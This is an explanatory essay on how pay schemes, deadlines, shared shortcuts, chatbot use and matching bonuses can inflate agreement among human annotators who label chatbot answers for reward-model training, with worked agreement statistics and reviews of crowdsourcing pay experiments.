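# How pay, time limits and task design create artificial agreement among data annotators

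## Annotation work and how agreement is measured

Data annotators label text, images or other material so that a computer system can learn from the labeled examples. An annotator might mark whether a comment is offensive, or read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. Companies that build AI systems often buy this work from vendors, which recruit and manage the annotators. When several annotators label the same item, the buyer can check how often they agree, and many buyers treat that figure as a measure of quality. For chatbot answers, some buyers also take agreement as a sign that people share a view of what a good answer is.

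Agreement can also result from working conditions. Annotators paid a fixed fee per task may all skim in the same way, and those who kept giving unusual answers may no longer have the job. Following a single judgement from start to finish helps show where these conditions could affect it.

### From a developer's order to a reward model

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined MultiPref, a research dataset of about 10,000 answer pairs. In one pair, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One model's answer lists factors to consider in 356 words. The other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

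In a commercial project, a pair like this reaches an annotator through a contract. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on training models from human judgements, describes the usual process. The developer finds a vendor, and the two agree on instructions, often a long document of priorities and corner cases. The vendor's annotators then label the pairs and return them in weekly batches. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks. Developers want the pairs to contain answers from their own current models, because those comparisons train the models best, so they can't delay the work until everyone is ready. They expect to throw out more of the early batches than of later ones, while they and the vendor are still working out what they want.

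Developers publish little about this work. Lambert calls preference collection one of the most opaque parts of the process and, as of 2026, knows of no open model whose makers have released all their human preference data along with the collection methods. System cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models, give only an outline. Anthropic's card for Claude 4, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, mentions data-labelling services and paid contractors. Its card for Claude Opus 4.8, excerpted by the company-policy tracker ConductAtlas, lists "preference selection" among the jobs of workers on data platforms. Developers also use AI models as judges, and outsiders don't know what share of the judgments comes from people.

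The annotator sees a prompt and two answers, then marks a preference on a scale, which may have five points with a tie in the middle or eight points and no tie. Developers commonly reduce this mark to a binary signal before training, so a slight preference and a strong one may produce the same label. In MultiPref, four people judged each pair of answers. When annotators disagree, the standard practice is to aggregate their labels into one, usually by majority vote.

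The result is a preference dataset, a collection of prompts with two or more answers and a record of which answer people preferred. It serves to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score, r. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey that shares its main title with Lambert's book, set out the usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the gap between their scores:

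P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A gap of zero means both answers are equally likely to be chosen, and a gap of 2 means A wins about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If three of the four annotators pick the short necklace answer, a reward model trained on all four votes fits them best with a gap of about 1.1, which corresponds to 75%. A majority vote leaves only one recorded choice, for the short answer, so the fit on that pair keeps improving as the gap widens. Keeping every vote doesn't fully solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues trained reward models both ways, and both kinds scored contested pairs about as decisively as pairs on which people agreed.

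Finally, the developer trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. The score already reflects any habits the annotators shared.

### Counting agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items to which two annotators give the same label. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey of agreement measures, works through a case in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

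| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B: statement** | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| **B: request** | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| **Total** | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The two match on 20 + 50 = 70 items, a raw agreement of 0.70. Some of those matches would have happened anyway. Annotator A chooses "statement" 30% of the time and annotator B 40%. If each had handed out labels at random in those proportions, both would have chosen "statement" on 0.30 × 0.40 = 12% of the items and "request" on 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%. Chance alone gives 0.54. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is the agreement found beyond chance divided by the agreement available beyond chance. With Aₒ for observed agreement and Aₑ for the agreement expected by chance:

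κ = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. If 95% of the utterances in a collection are statements, two annotators who label at random in that proportion will agree on 90.5% of them, so a raw agreement of 90% gives a kappa slightly below zero. A buyer can raise raw agreement by offering fewer categories, because two people who pick uniformly at random agree half the time with two categories and a third of the time with three.

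Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

In the example, the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 0.30. The expected disagreement, Dₑ, is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (70 "statement" and 130 "request") will differ. This is 2 × (70/200) × (130/199), or about 0.457, which makes alpha 0.34. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a recent guide to these measures, treats alpha as equivalent to kappa when there are two annotators and no missing labels. The figures are close but not identical, because kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies and alpha pools them. Alpha has the advantages that it works for any number of annotators, tolerates missing labels, and can treat labels that are close together on a scale as a smaller disagreement than labels that are far apart. Missing labels are normal. *Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015)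 described a standard practice in which only one person sees most examples, often more than 90% of them, and agreement is calculated from the few that annotators share.

The correction for chance removes only agreement that has nothing to do with the items. If two annotators never read the answers and each click the left-hand one at random 90% of the time, their raw agreement and chance agreement are both 82%, so kappa is zero. If they still don't read but always choose the longer answer, which appears on the left in half the pairs, they agree on everything. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 1, its maximum. The correction therefore can't remove agreement produced by a shared shortcut, a low-effort rule that many annotators follow independently, as long as the rule depends on something visible in the items.

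### Why annotators disagree

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on disagreement, groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators. It also separates random from systematic variation. For preference judgements, four causes of disagreement need to be distinguished.

The simplest cause of disagreement is that someone clicks the wrong button or misses a mistake in an answer. Zhang and colleagues examined samples of answer pairs that annotators disagreed on and found that errors or broken output in the answers contributed to 14% of the MultiPref cases and 24% of those from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset.

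Annotators can also disagree because the item is ambiguous. In one HelpSteer2 prompt, the user tells the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the model introduces itself as a database in chatty prose. In the other, it prints a command prompt and waits for input. Both are sensible ways to follow the instruction. Underspecified prompts like this one figured in about a fifth of the contested pairs in each dataset.

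Annotators may also interpret the question differently. "Better" can mean more accurate, or more useful to the person who asked. *Interrater Disagreement Resolution* (Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti, 2021) reports a case unrelated to chatbots, in which a team checked philosophy articles for several things, including "wide-scope" historical claims. The team had never agreed on how broad a claim had to be to count as wide-scope. Kappa was about 0.45 on the questions about these claims, compared with 0.71 for the task as a whole.

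Annotators can also disagree because they hold different values. One MultiPref prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer rejects the idea, and the other starts listing ways. Two annotators can read both answers carefully, understand the question the same way and still choose differently.

The most common factor in the contested pairs was a difference in length, which played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. It doesn't fit clearly under any of these headings, because someone who prefers the 53-word necklace answer may generally prefer short answers or may have pictured a user in a hurry. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement in the two datasets reflects individual preferences rather than error. That seems plausible, but they inferred the causes from their own reading of the pairs, and when three of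 them classified the same examples, their kappa was only 0.59 for one dataset and 0.58 for the other.

*Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) reports an even harder case, in which two postdoctoral researchers labelled items from four language tasks as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their kappa ranged from 0.47 on the best task to 0.02 on the worst. The labels they eventually settled on didn't explain how much 16 crowdworkers had agreed with one another or with their own answers from two weeks earlier. The experiment was small, with 50 items per task, but if trained readers who can see the items can't reliably tell why people differ, nobody will recover the reason from a single coefficient. The 30 mismatches in the worked table could all be slips or all be differences of principle, and kappa would be 0.35 either way.

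The cause of disagreement strongly affects what a model learns. Reidsma and Carletta showed this by simulation in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008). They generated 3,000 items with known true labels, corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. They tested it on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels, which are all a real project would have, and the true ones. When the simulated annotators made random errors, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because random errors contain no pattern to learn. When the annotators overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and testing against the corrupted labels could overstate its performance. This happened below a kappa of about 0.55 when the items' features were very strongly linked to the true labels. When the link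 was weak, it could happen even above 0.8, the value that the field commonly took as a guarantee of sound data.

### Reliability, validity and two views of disagreement

An annotation procedure is reliable if other annotators, given the same items and instructions, produce similar labels. It is valid if the labels measure what they are meant to measure. Agreement is evidence of reliability. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, since annotators who contradict one another can't all be right about a matter of fact, but they warn that "achieving good agreement cannot ensure validity", because annotators may share a prejudice.

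Aroyo and Welty describe a case in which annotators' shared knowledge affected their labels. They wanted to know which medical relations a sentence expresses. One sentence said only that a physician was the first to identify the relationship between haemophilia and a joint disease. Medical experts marked it as stating that one causes the other, because they knew that to be true. Lay annotators, who tended to read more literally, did not. A panel of such experts could agree perfectly on that sentence and still be wrong about what it expresses. Similarly, the annotators who always choose the longer answer produce labels that accurately measure length, and any replacement who follows the same rule will reproduce them.

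Researchers have long debated how much disagreement a project should accept. Oortwijn and colleagues hold the older view that disagreement is a fault to remove. If a dataset is to serve as ground truth, the reference against which others train and test systems, they want agreement of 1 and take anything less as a sign that someone designed or described the task badly. Their procedure has annotators fix the key concepts, label independently, compare labels, and discuss every mismatch. In one test, annotators who scored paragraphs by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine went from a kappa of about 0.65 to full agreement. In the study of philosophy articles, the team traced 62% of its disagreements to an annotator's own inconsistent scoring and 21% to unclear instructions or an unclear task. The rest came from uneven expertise and simple mistakes, and none from a real difference of interpretation.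 This is good evidence that such faults cause much disagreement, at least among small teams of academics who can talk to each other. The kappa of 1 is weaker evidence, because the procedure continues until everyone agrees.

Aroyo and Welty take the opposite view, that disagreement is information. They list seven "myths" of annotation, among them that every example has one correct reading and that detailed guidelines help. They argue that precise guidelines eliminate disagreement without improving the data, "perfuming the agreement scores" by making people choose labels they don't believe in. One set of guidelines from 2002 told annotators to assume that geographic relations never change, so a sentence saying that Monica Lewinsky had come somewhere to get away from the chaos in the nation's capital counted as placing her in the capital. Aroyo and Welty argue from cases like this one, not from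 a trial comparing long guidelines with short ones. They propose collecting many labels per item, 15 or more in their medical work, and keeping the full spread of labels. The labels are then unanimous for clear sentences and split for vague ones. Much recent research has followed them, and Xu and Jurgens describe a shift towards models that predict the spread.

The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Oortwijn and colleagues exempt projects whose purpose is to collect different viewpoints, and Aroyo and Welty discard annotators who consistently disagree with the crowd and generally match no one else. They differ over whether a given task has one right answer once it is properly specified. Choosing the better chatbot answer is hard to classify because it often mixes a prescriptive task, applying the developer's written rules, with a descriptive one, giving one's own view. The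 same project can therefore produce disagreement that looks like a fault, as when annotators split over a factual error, and disagreement that looks like information, as when they split over the necklace answers.

### Artificial consensus

Researchers have studied the causes of agreement less than the causes of disagreement. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on annotation and argue that much consensus is a product of labour discipline. Annotators report that requesters disapprove of subjective answers and that departing from the instructions can lead to rejected work and lost pay, so they supply what they think the requester wants. The review is a qualitative synthesis and does not estimate the size of this effect.

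Artificial agreement is agreement that comes from the pay, time limits, worker screening, instructions or task layout. It would shrink if those conditions changed while the items and the pool of possible annotators stayed the same. Suppose that 90 in 100 annotators paid a few cents per comparison choose the longer of two answers, but only 60 in 100 from the same pool do so when paid by the hour. Two random annotators from the group paid per comparison agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and two from the hourly group agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. The difference of 0.30 is the artificial part of the first group's agreement.

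"Artificial" is a neutral term here. A rule that factual errors always lose will produce agreement that would shrink without the rule, and a developer may want that agreement. Working conditions can also reduce agreement, as when long sessions without breaks tire people and their answers vary more. Artificial consensus arises before anyone has recorded a differing opinion, which distinguishes it from the effects of aggregation. *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), a successor to *Truth Is a Lie*, objects that majority votes and small numbers of annotators create "artificial data", but in that case the differing opinions exist and the project fails to capture or keep them.

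The best evidence would come from experiments that change one condition and measure agreement before and after. Many studies of pay and deadlines instead measured accuracy against an answer key, and agreement is hard to infer from accuracy. Suppose two annotators each answer 70% of a set of questions correctly, and each question has two possible answers. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the items. If they never err on the same item, they agree on 40%, and if they make exactly the same errors, they agree on 100%. A deadline that lowers accuracy may therefore lower or raise agreement, depending on whether hurried people make different mistakes or the same ones.

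## Pay levels, effort and shared shortcuts

Whether hurried annotators make the same mistakes or different ones depends on what they do when they stop paying attention. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume that an annotator judges each pair of answers carefully with some probability η and otherwise picks one at random. They treat a careful judgement as a random draw from the population, so if 60% of people prefer the longer answer, a careful annotator has a 60% chance of picking it. Annotators don't have to act in bad faith to fit this model. They get tired or don't know the subject, and they find ways to save effort when nobody checks their work.

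It is doubtful that inattentive annotators choose at random. Someone who doesn't want to read 356 words about necklaces may do so, but picking whichever answer looks more thorough is no harder and probably feels more like doing the job. If many annotators take this same shortcut, their inattention increases agreement, whereas random choices would reduce it.

### Replacing the coin with a rule

Suppose that a share p of people prefer the longer answer in a pair, and that an inattentive annotator picks it with probability s. The chance that any one annotator picks the longer answer is then

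q = ηp + (1 − η)s

Two annotators who work independently agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², or ½ + 2(q − ½)². The table compares three groups at p = 0.6. In the third, inattentive annotators choose the longer answer 95% of the time. The longer answer appears first in half the pairs, so chance agreement is 50% in all three groups.

| | Picks longer answer | Agreement | Kappa | Gap in reward score |
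|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judgements careful | 60% | 52% | 0.04 | 0.41 |
| Half careful, half coin flips | 55% | 50.5% | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Half careful, half length rule | 77.5% | 65% | 0.30 | 1.24 |

If the shortcut is a coin flip, s is ½. The distance between q and ½ shrinks in proportion to η, and the agreement above 50% shrinks with the square of η, so halving the effort cuts that excess to a quarter, from two points to half a point. In this case, a buyer could treat a fall in agreement as a sign that people had stopped trying. That inference fails for the annotators in the bottom row, who try no harder than those in the middle row but whose agreement is 13 points higher than that of a fully careful group. Their kappa is also higher than the careful group's, at 0.30 compared with 0.04, so correcting for chance doesn't reveal the shortcut.

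The final column gives the difference in score that a Bradley-Terry reward model would fit to each set of labels. Coin flips halve the difference produced by the population's mild preference for length, while the shortcut triples it.

A shared rule can also lower agreement. Suppose the longer answer contains a factual error, and 90% of careful readers reject it. Two careful annotators would then agree 82% of the time. If half the judgements follow the length rule instead, the longer answer gets 52.5% of the votes and agreement drops to about 50%. The shortcut therefore reduces agreement on pairs where careful annotators would mostly agree, while creating artificial agreement on pairs where they would split. In a dataset with both kinds of pair, these effects could cancel out, so average agreement would look normal.

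Comparing annotators with an expert may not catch the problem either. If the expert leans 60–40 towards longer answers, like everyone else, a careful annotator will match the expert on 52% of contested pairs and a coin-flipper on 50%. Someone who follows the length rule, picking the longer answer 95% of the time, will match on 59% (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4), the highest rate of the three.

Even random inattention is hard to detect in preference work. Liu and colleagues calculated how many labels an expert would need to inspect to tell a fully committed annotator from one who answers some items carelessly. For three of the four preference datasets they examined, the number was between 100 and 500 per annotator, even under optimistic assumptions, because most of the pairs were close calls. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a weekly check would mean redoing a large part of the work.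 Liu and colleagues propose showing annotators some pairs twice instead. This exposes random answers, but an annotator who follows a fixed rule would mostly pass.

### What a piece rate rewards

Developers and platforms often pay annotators a piece rate, a fixed sum per task. At 20 cents per comparison, someone who spends two minutes reading both necklace answers and thinking about them can do 30 comparisons an hour and earn $6. Someone who checks which answer is longer might need 15 seconds, and so could do 240 an hour and earn $48. Raising the rate to 40 cents doubles both figures, so the careful annotator still earns one-eighth as much. Hourly pay removes the reward for speed unless the employer also sets an output target, but skimming is still less tiring than reading.

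What stops everyone from skimming is partly conscience and partly the fear of not being paid. Much of the research on this comes from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where requesters post small tasks and workers choose which to do. A requester there can reject finished work, in which case the worker earns nothing and loses standing with future requesters. Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, build this into a model of how workers choose the quality of their work, x:

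U(x) = B × P(base pay | x) + b × P(bonus | x) − c(x)

Here B is the base payment, b is any bonus and c(x) is the effort the worker needs to reach quality x. The probabilities are the worker's own guesses about what the requester will accept. A larger base payment improves the work only if the worker thinks better work is more likely to earn it. If payment is certain whatever the quality, the worker receives B at every x, so raising B does not improve the work.

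When a task has right answers, better work usually means more accurate work. When a requester asks annotators which chatbot answer they prefer, it is less clear what would keep their work from being rejected. Munir and colleagues found that some annotators, fearing rejection, gave the answers they thought the requester wanted. Under this model, higher pay could make such annotators try harder to guess the expected answer, which would raise agreement without making the labels reflect their own views any better. None of the pay experiments below tested this.

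### Experiments on pay and accuracy

The most cited early result is that higher pay gets people to do more work but not better work. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published experiments on pay and performance in 2009, and The Penn Gazette's *The “Dark Matter” of Social Interaction* describes one of them from a lecture by Watts. People had to put jumbled traffic-camera pictures, taken two seconds apart, back in order, which is difficult when the cars are barely moving. Mason and Watts assigned each person to one of three pay levels without telling them. The number of tasks people completed rose linearly with pay, but their accuracy didn't measurably improve. Mason and Watts didn't report how often people made the same mistakes.

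Two years later, Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues described a similar pattern in earlier research in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance*. Higher pay generally made workers more willing to take a task or quicker to do it. They then studied pay alongside intrinsic motivation, the satisfaction people get from the work itself. They measured task performance, so they didn't examine disagreement either.

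Ho and colleagues found that pay can improve quality in some kinds of task. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words containing 20 spelling mistakes the researchers had added. Everyone saw an offer of 50 cents before accepting. The researchers then randomly assigned workers to get no bonus, an unconditional bonus of $1, or a bonus of $1 if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found. Workers in both bonus groups found about 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. The conditional bonus was much cheaper, since workers in that group earned an average of 97 cents in total, compared with $1.50 for those with the unconditional bonus.

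Ho and colleagues suspected that the unconditional bonus worked because workers were trying to protect a larger payment from rejection, and they tested this in the same experiment. They told half the workers that finding a single mistake would guarantee the base payment. The guarantee cut the number of mistakes found by 1.5 among workers with no bonus and by 1.3 among those with the unconditional bonus. Workers apparently treat ordinary flat payments as if they depended on quality. This may also explain the earlier null results, in which the tasks were often easy or came with instructions that specified how much work was enough.

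The size of the bonus mattered more than the exact target. In a further experiment with 50 cents of base pay, a 5-cent bonus did little or nothing, and workers found about 1.4 more mistakes for each extra dollar of bonus. Targets of 25% and 75% worked about equally well. Workers told to find at least five mistakes did much worse than those asked for 25% of what others found, though the text contained 20 mistakes, which made the two targets roughly equal. Workers didn't know that, and those with the percentage target seem to have looked for more mistakes to be sure of meeting it.

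Bonuses of $1 had no clear effect on two other tasks. The 220 workers who transcribed handwriting already got 95% of the words right without a bonus, so they had little room to improve. The 400 who transcribed short clips of heavily accented speech got only about 75% right, but Ho and colleagues think these workers couldn't make out any more of the words. In both tasks, workers who took longer did no better, whereas proofreaders found another 0.42 mistakes for each extra minute they spent. Ho and colleagues conclude that money improves quality only where effort does, and they suggest running a small pilot to see whether slower workers do better before paying for bonuses.

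All these outcomes are scores against an answer key. How they apply to agreement depends on what extra effort does when annotators compare chatbot answers. Finding a false claim in a long answer is a lot like proofreading. People who take more time are more likely to find it, and those who find it will tend to mark the same answer down. Spending more time on the necklace answers won't bring annotators to the same choice, and may just make them surer of their different tastes. Better pay could therefore raise agreement when one answer contains a false claim, but lower it when the choice is a matter of taste, because annotators would rely less on shared shortcuts.

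Ho and colleagues' results also don't show what happens when an accuracy bonus depends on a faulty measure. Liu and colleagues analyse such bonuses mathematically, for a company that can't observe effort and has to rely on n checked labels. They compare each payment scheme with an ideal one in which the company sees effort directly. The company's loss relative to that ideal shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a single bonus for passing a threshold, and faster, in proportion to 1/n, with pay that rises steadily with measured quality. The difference is already considerable at 400 checked labels. But the proofs assume that inattentive annotators label at random. If they choose the longer answer instead, and the measure is agreement with an expert who mildly prefers longer answers, checking more labels makes the company more certain to reward inattentive annotators.

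### The one pay experiment that measured agreement

Kazai, Kamps and Milic-Frayling come closest to a direct test in *An Analysis of Human Factors and Label Accuracy in Crowdsourcing Relevance Judgments*. They asked Mechanical Turk workers whether scanned pages from old books were relevant to a search, such as one for historical accounts of the sinking of the Titanic. Volunteers from the research community had already judged the 800 pages, and their judgments served as the answer key. Workers received 10 or 25 cents for a task of 5 or 10 pages. Half the tasks were open to anyone, and half only to workers with more than 100 approved tasks and an approval rate above 95%. Three workers judged every page under each of the eight combinations of pay, task length and eligibility, producing 19,200 labels.

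Overall, agreement was higher at the higher rate. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.21 at 10 cents and 0.27 at 25 cents, and accuracy was 61% and 64%. The averages hide a good deal, however:

| Who could take the task | Pages per task | Kappa at 10 cents | Kappa at 25 cents | Accuracy at 10 cents | Accuracy at 25 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | 5 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 62% | 55% |
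| Anyone | 10 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 59% | 64% |
| Workers with a good record | 5 | 0.20 | 0.39 | 63% | 71% |
| Workers with a good record | 10 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 60% | 70% |

Among workers with a good record, higher pay nearly doubled kappa. This looks like the coin-flip model in reverse, with less noise leading to more agreement on the right answer. The gain meets the definition of artificial consensus because it depended on pay, but few buyers would want to remove it, since accuracy also rose.

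In the open five-page tasks, agreement and accuracy both fell at the higher pay rate. Kazai and colleagues traced the poor results in the better-paid open tasks to people who marked more than 80% of pages as relevant. These people submitted 115 of the better-paid open tasks, compared with 5 of the open tasks that paid 10 cents. Many got past the spam filter by typing in enough of the verification words that the researchers had included to catch careless work. They shared a shortcut, but they used it regardless of what was on the page, so kappa discounts the agreement it produced.

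These workers mostly agreed less when pay was lower, which is evidence against the idea that bad pay creates artificial consensus by making everybody take the same shortcuts. That may not hold for chatbot answers, because one answer is nearly always visibly longer or better formatted than the other, while a book page offers a skimmer few obvious cues. Pay was also low in every condition, so the experiment can't show what happens when it goes from poor to decent. At the average speed of accepted work, the open ten-page tasks at 10 cents paid about 86 cents an hour, and the best-paid of the tasks for workers with a good record paid about $3.

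Higher pay may improve accuracy only up to a point. Accuracy rose from 60% at 1 cent per page to 67% at 2.5 cents, then fell to 63% at 5 cents. The researchers calculated kappa only after rejecting suspicious work, which included 4,293 wrong labels from the lower-paid tasks and 1,990 from the better-paid ones, so the agreement they report is partly a result of this filtering.

### Pay where there is no right answer

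Unlike requesters of proofreading, political scientists who want to know what people think have no correct answers to check responses against. In *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments*, Andersen and Lau (2018) paid 364 Mechanical Turk workers $2, $4, $6 or $8 for a study that could take an hour. Participants followed a simulated election campaign, chose which news items to read about the candidates, and voted in a primary and a general election. The researchers found no consistent effect of pay on who signed up, how attentive they were, how much they read or what they thought of the candidates.

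They didn't calculate agreement, but their voting figures allow a rough estimate. In the race for executive office, the Democrat's share was 66% at $2, 67% at $4, 63% at $6 and 68% at $8. If everyone else voted for the opponent, two randomly chosen people from the same pay group would have voted alike about 55%, 56%, 53% and 57% of the time. The same estimate for the House race ranges from 52% to 56%. In both races, agreement stayed about the same as pay rose from $2 to $8.

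With 70 to 99 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect, and there were a few hints of one. During the primary, 88% of the $2 group passed one attention check and 86% passed another, while everyone in the other groups passed both. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it disappeared by the general election, when participants should have been more tired. Lower-paid participants were also more confident that they had voted for the House candidate they preferred. That result was significant, but Andersen and Lau treat it as an isolated finding among dozens of comparisons, which seems right.

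A vote also differs from a chatbot comparison in the shortcut it offers. People who don't want to read about the candidates can vote for their usual party, but Democrats and Republicans will still disagree. In a chatbot comparison, the length of an answer gives all annotators the same cue.

### Who takes the work, and how much of it

Pay also affects who the annotators are. Ho and colleagues assumed that if they posted a task at two different rates, most workers would choose the better-paid version, and the comparison would be between different groups of people. So for an experiment on spotting differences between pictures, they first recruited a pool of workers, then randomly assigned 800 of them to four payment schemes and showed each person only one offer. Workers offered $1.50 still did better than those offered 50 cents, so pay changed how people worked, at least in that task.

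Kazai and colleagues deliberately let workers choose between tasks at two pay rates, and only 48 of the 348 workers did tasks at both. Accuracy was higher on the better-paid tasks when averaged by task, but the difference wasn't significant when averaged by worker, which gives each person equal weight. The higher rate seems to have drawn more work from people who were already accurate. They conclude that higher pay can encourage better work but can also attract more dishonest workers, particularly those with no reputation to lose.

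Selection could matter more when a task is subjective. *Paid Crowdsourcing, Low Income Contributors, and Subjectivity* compared emotion labels from contributors in richer and poorer countries, as measured by GDP. Contributors from poorer countries worked faster and gave less diverse answers, which the researchers also rated as lower in quality. The researchers suggest that money may have motivated the speed, since a payment below the minimum wage in a rich country is worth more in a poorer one.

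If that is the reason, a low rate would attract people for whom speed matters most and turn away some whose answers vary more, so agreement could rise even if no individual worked differently. But a country's GDP is a crude proxy for a person's income, and it correlates with language and culture, which both affect how people describe emotions. "Quality" is also hard to assess when there is no correct answer. The study gives a reason to compare annotators' answers across pay rates within one country, which would be a better test.

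A piece rate can have a similar effect after people have taken the job, by changing how much each of them contributes. In a hypothetical pool of 40 annotators, 10 follow the length rule and 30 judge carefully, with the same tastes as before. If they all label the same number of pairs, two labels on the same pair will agree about 57% of the time. If the 10 instead work eight times as fast, as in the 20-cent example, for the same hours as the others, they produce 73% of the labels. Agreement then rises to about 75% and kappa from 0.14 to 0.50, though nobody has changed their mind or their method. A buyer who counts 40 annotators may not notice that a quarter of them supplied most of the data.

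Real projects have this kind of imbalance. In Kazai and colleagues' experiment, the 14% of workers who took tasks at both pay rates completed 39% of all the tasks. In the open ten-page tasks at 10 cents, accuracy was only 35% before filtering, largely because a handful of poor workers had done much of the work, and 59% after the filter removed them. The filter caught them because they worked fast and skipped the verification words. A fast worker who followed a plausible rule would be harder to detect.

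### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Since the end of 2022, annotators have been able to paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and ask which is better. This shortcut beats judging by length. It takes seconds, so annotators paid per item can earn more by using it, and the chatbot's verdict will usually sound well reasoned.

In an early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had Mechanical Turk workers summarise the abstracts of medical papers. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero later surveyed people on an online research platform for *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), and 34% admitted to having used a language model for help with open-ended questions.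 Zhang, Xu and Alvero also found that model-written answers were more similar to one another than answers people had written before ChatGPT existed.

Both figures are for writing tasks, where a chatbot saves the most work. Annotators may use chatbots less for tasks that need only a click, or more if the answers they must judge are long and technical. Chatbot use is harder to detect in these tasks because a click contains no text for a classifier to examine.

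The effect on agreement depends on the pair. Suppose careful people split 60–40 on a pair, and 30% of judgements come from annotators who consult the same model, which always gives the same verdict on that pair. Agreement rises from 52% to about 60% if the model's verdict matches the majority's, and falls to about 51% if it matches the minority's. Chatbots are also likely to be right about many factual errors, so these annotators could do well on accuracy checks and earn any bonus that depends on them. On contested pairs, the buyer would be paying several people for one model's verdict and counting it as several votes.

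## Paying annotators to agree with one another

Some payment rules reward annotators for agreeing with one another. Under one such rule, output agreement, two people label the same item without communicating and earn a reward if their labels match. The buyer needs no answer key, so the rule is attractive when nobody knows the right answer or when finding it would cost as much as the labelling. *Incentives for Truthful Reporting in Crowdsourcing* lists rewards for matching a peer among the ways to pay crowd workers without outside checks on quality.

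The classic example is the ESP Game, which Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish introduced in 2004. Two players see the same picture and type words that describe it, and they score points when both type the same word. Players labelled more than 100 million images this way. But Waggoner and Chen point out in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* (2014) that a player who recognises a woodcock may do better to type "bird", because the other player may not know the species.

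Developers publish too little about pay for anyone to know how many preference projects use a matching bonus. An employer can create much the same incentive without a bonus, for instance by dismissing annotators with low agreement scores.

### A dissenter's choice

Suppose an annotator has read two chatbot answers and prefers B, but expects 70% of the other annotators to say A. She earns a reward r if her label matches that of one other annotator, picked at random. Reporting B earns her 0.3r on average and reporting A earns 0.7r, so conforming is worth an extra 0.4r. If c is what it costs her to misreport, perhaps in discomfort or in lost pride in her work, she conforms when

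0.4r > c

With a reward of 10 cents, she says A unless honesty is worth at least 4 cents to her. Conforming would gain her only 1 cent if she expected 55% of the others to say A, but 8 cents if she expected 90%. The pressure to conform is therefore greatest on annotators who think hardly anyone agrees with them.

If annotators split 70–30 on a label and everyone in the minority conforms, the dataset shows unanimous agreement, and pairwise agreement rises from 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) to 100%. This consensus is artificial because the minority would dissent again if the buyer dropped the bonus.

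Some dissenters value honesty more than others, but as some conform, the rest stand to gain more by conforming too. Suppose the value they place on an honest label is spread evenly from 0 to 10 cents, and the reward for agreeing is 10 cents. At first, the 40% of dissenters who value it at less than 4 cents switch, which raises A's share from 70% to 82%. Conforming is now worth 6.4 cents, so more of them switch. If annotators can see or guess what the others are doing, this continues until everyone says A. If the values are spread from 0 to 20 cents instead, the process stops with A at about 79% and agreement at about 66%.

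Many people will give up money to avoid lying. Brown, Park and Velez (2026), in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, cite a meta-analysis of 90 papers in which people were paid according to the private outcomes they reported, such as die rolls. On average, they gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. In the authors' own laboratory experiment, with 159 participants, some people had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert" to make a choice, while others chose between the same options under neutral labels. People were more truthful when misreporting meant typing a false statement.

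Neither result concerns annotation, but they suggest that the wording of a question affects c. An annotator who prefers B but clicks A is plainly lying if asked "Which do you prefer?", but if asked "Which is better?" she can tell herself that the majority may have noticed something she missed.

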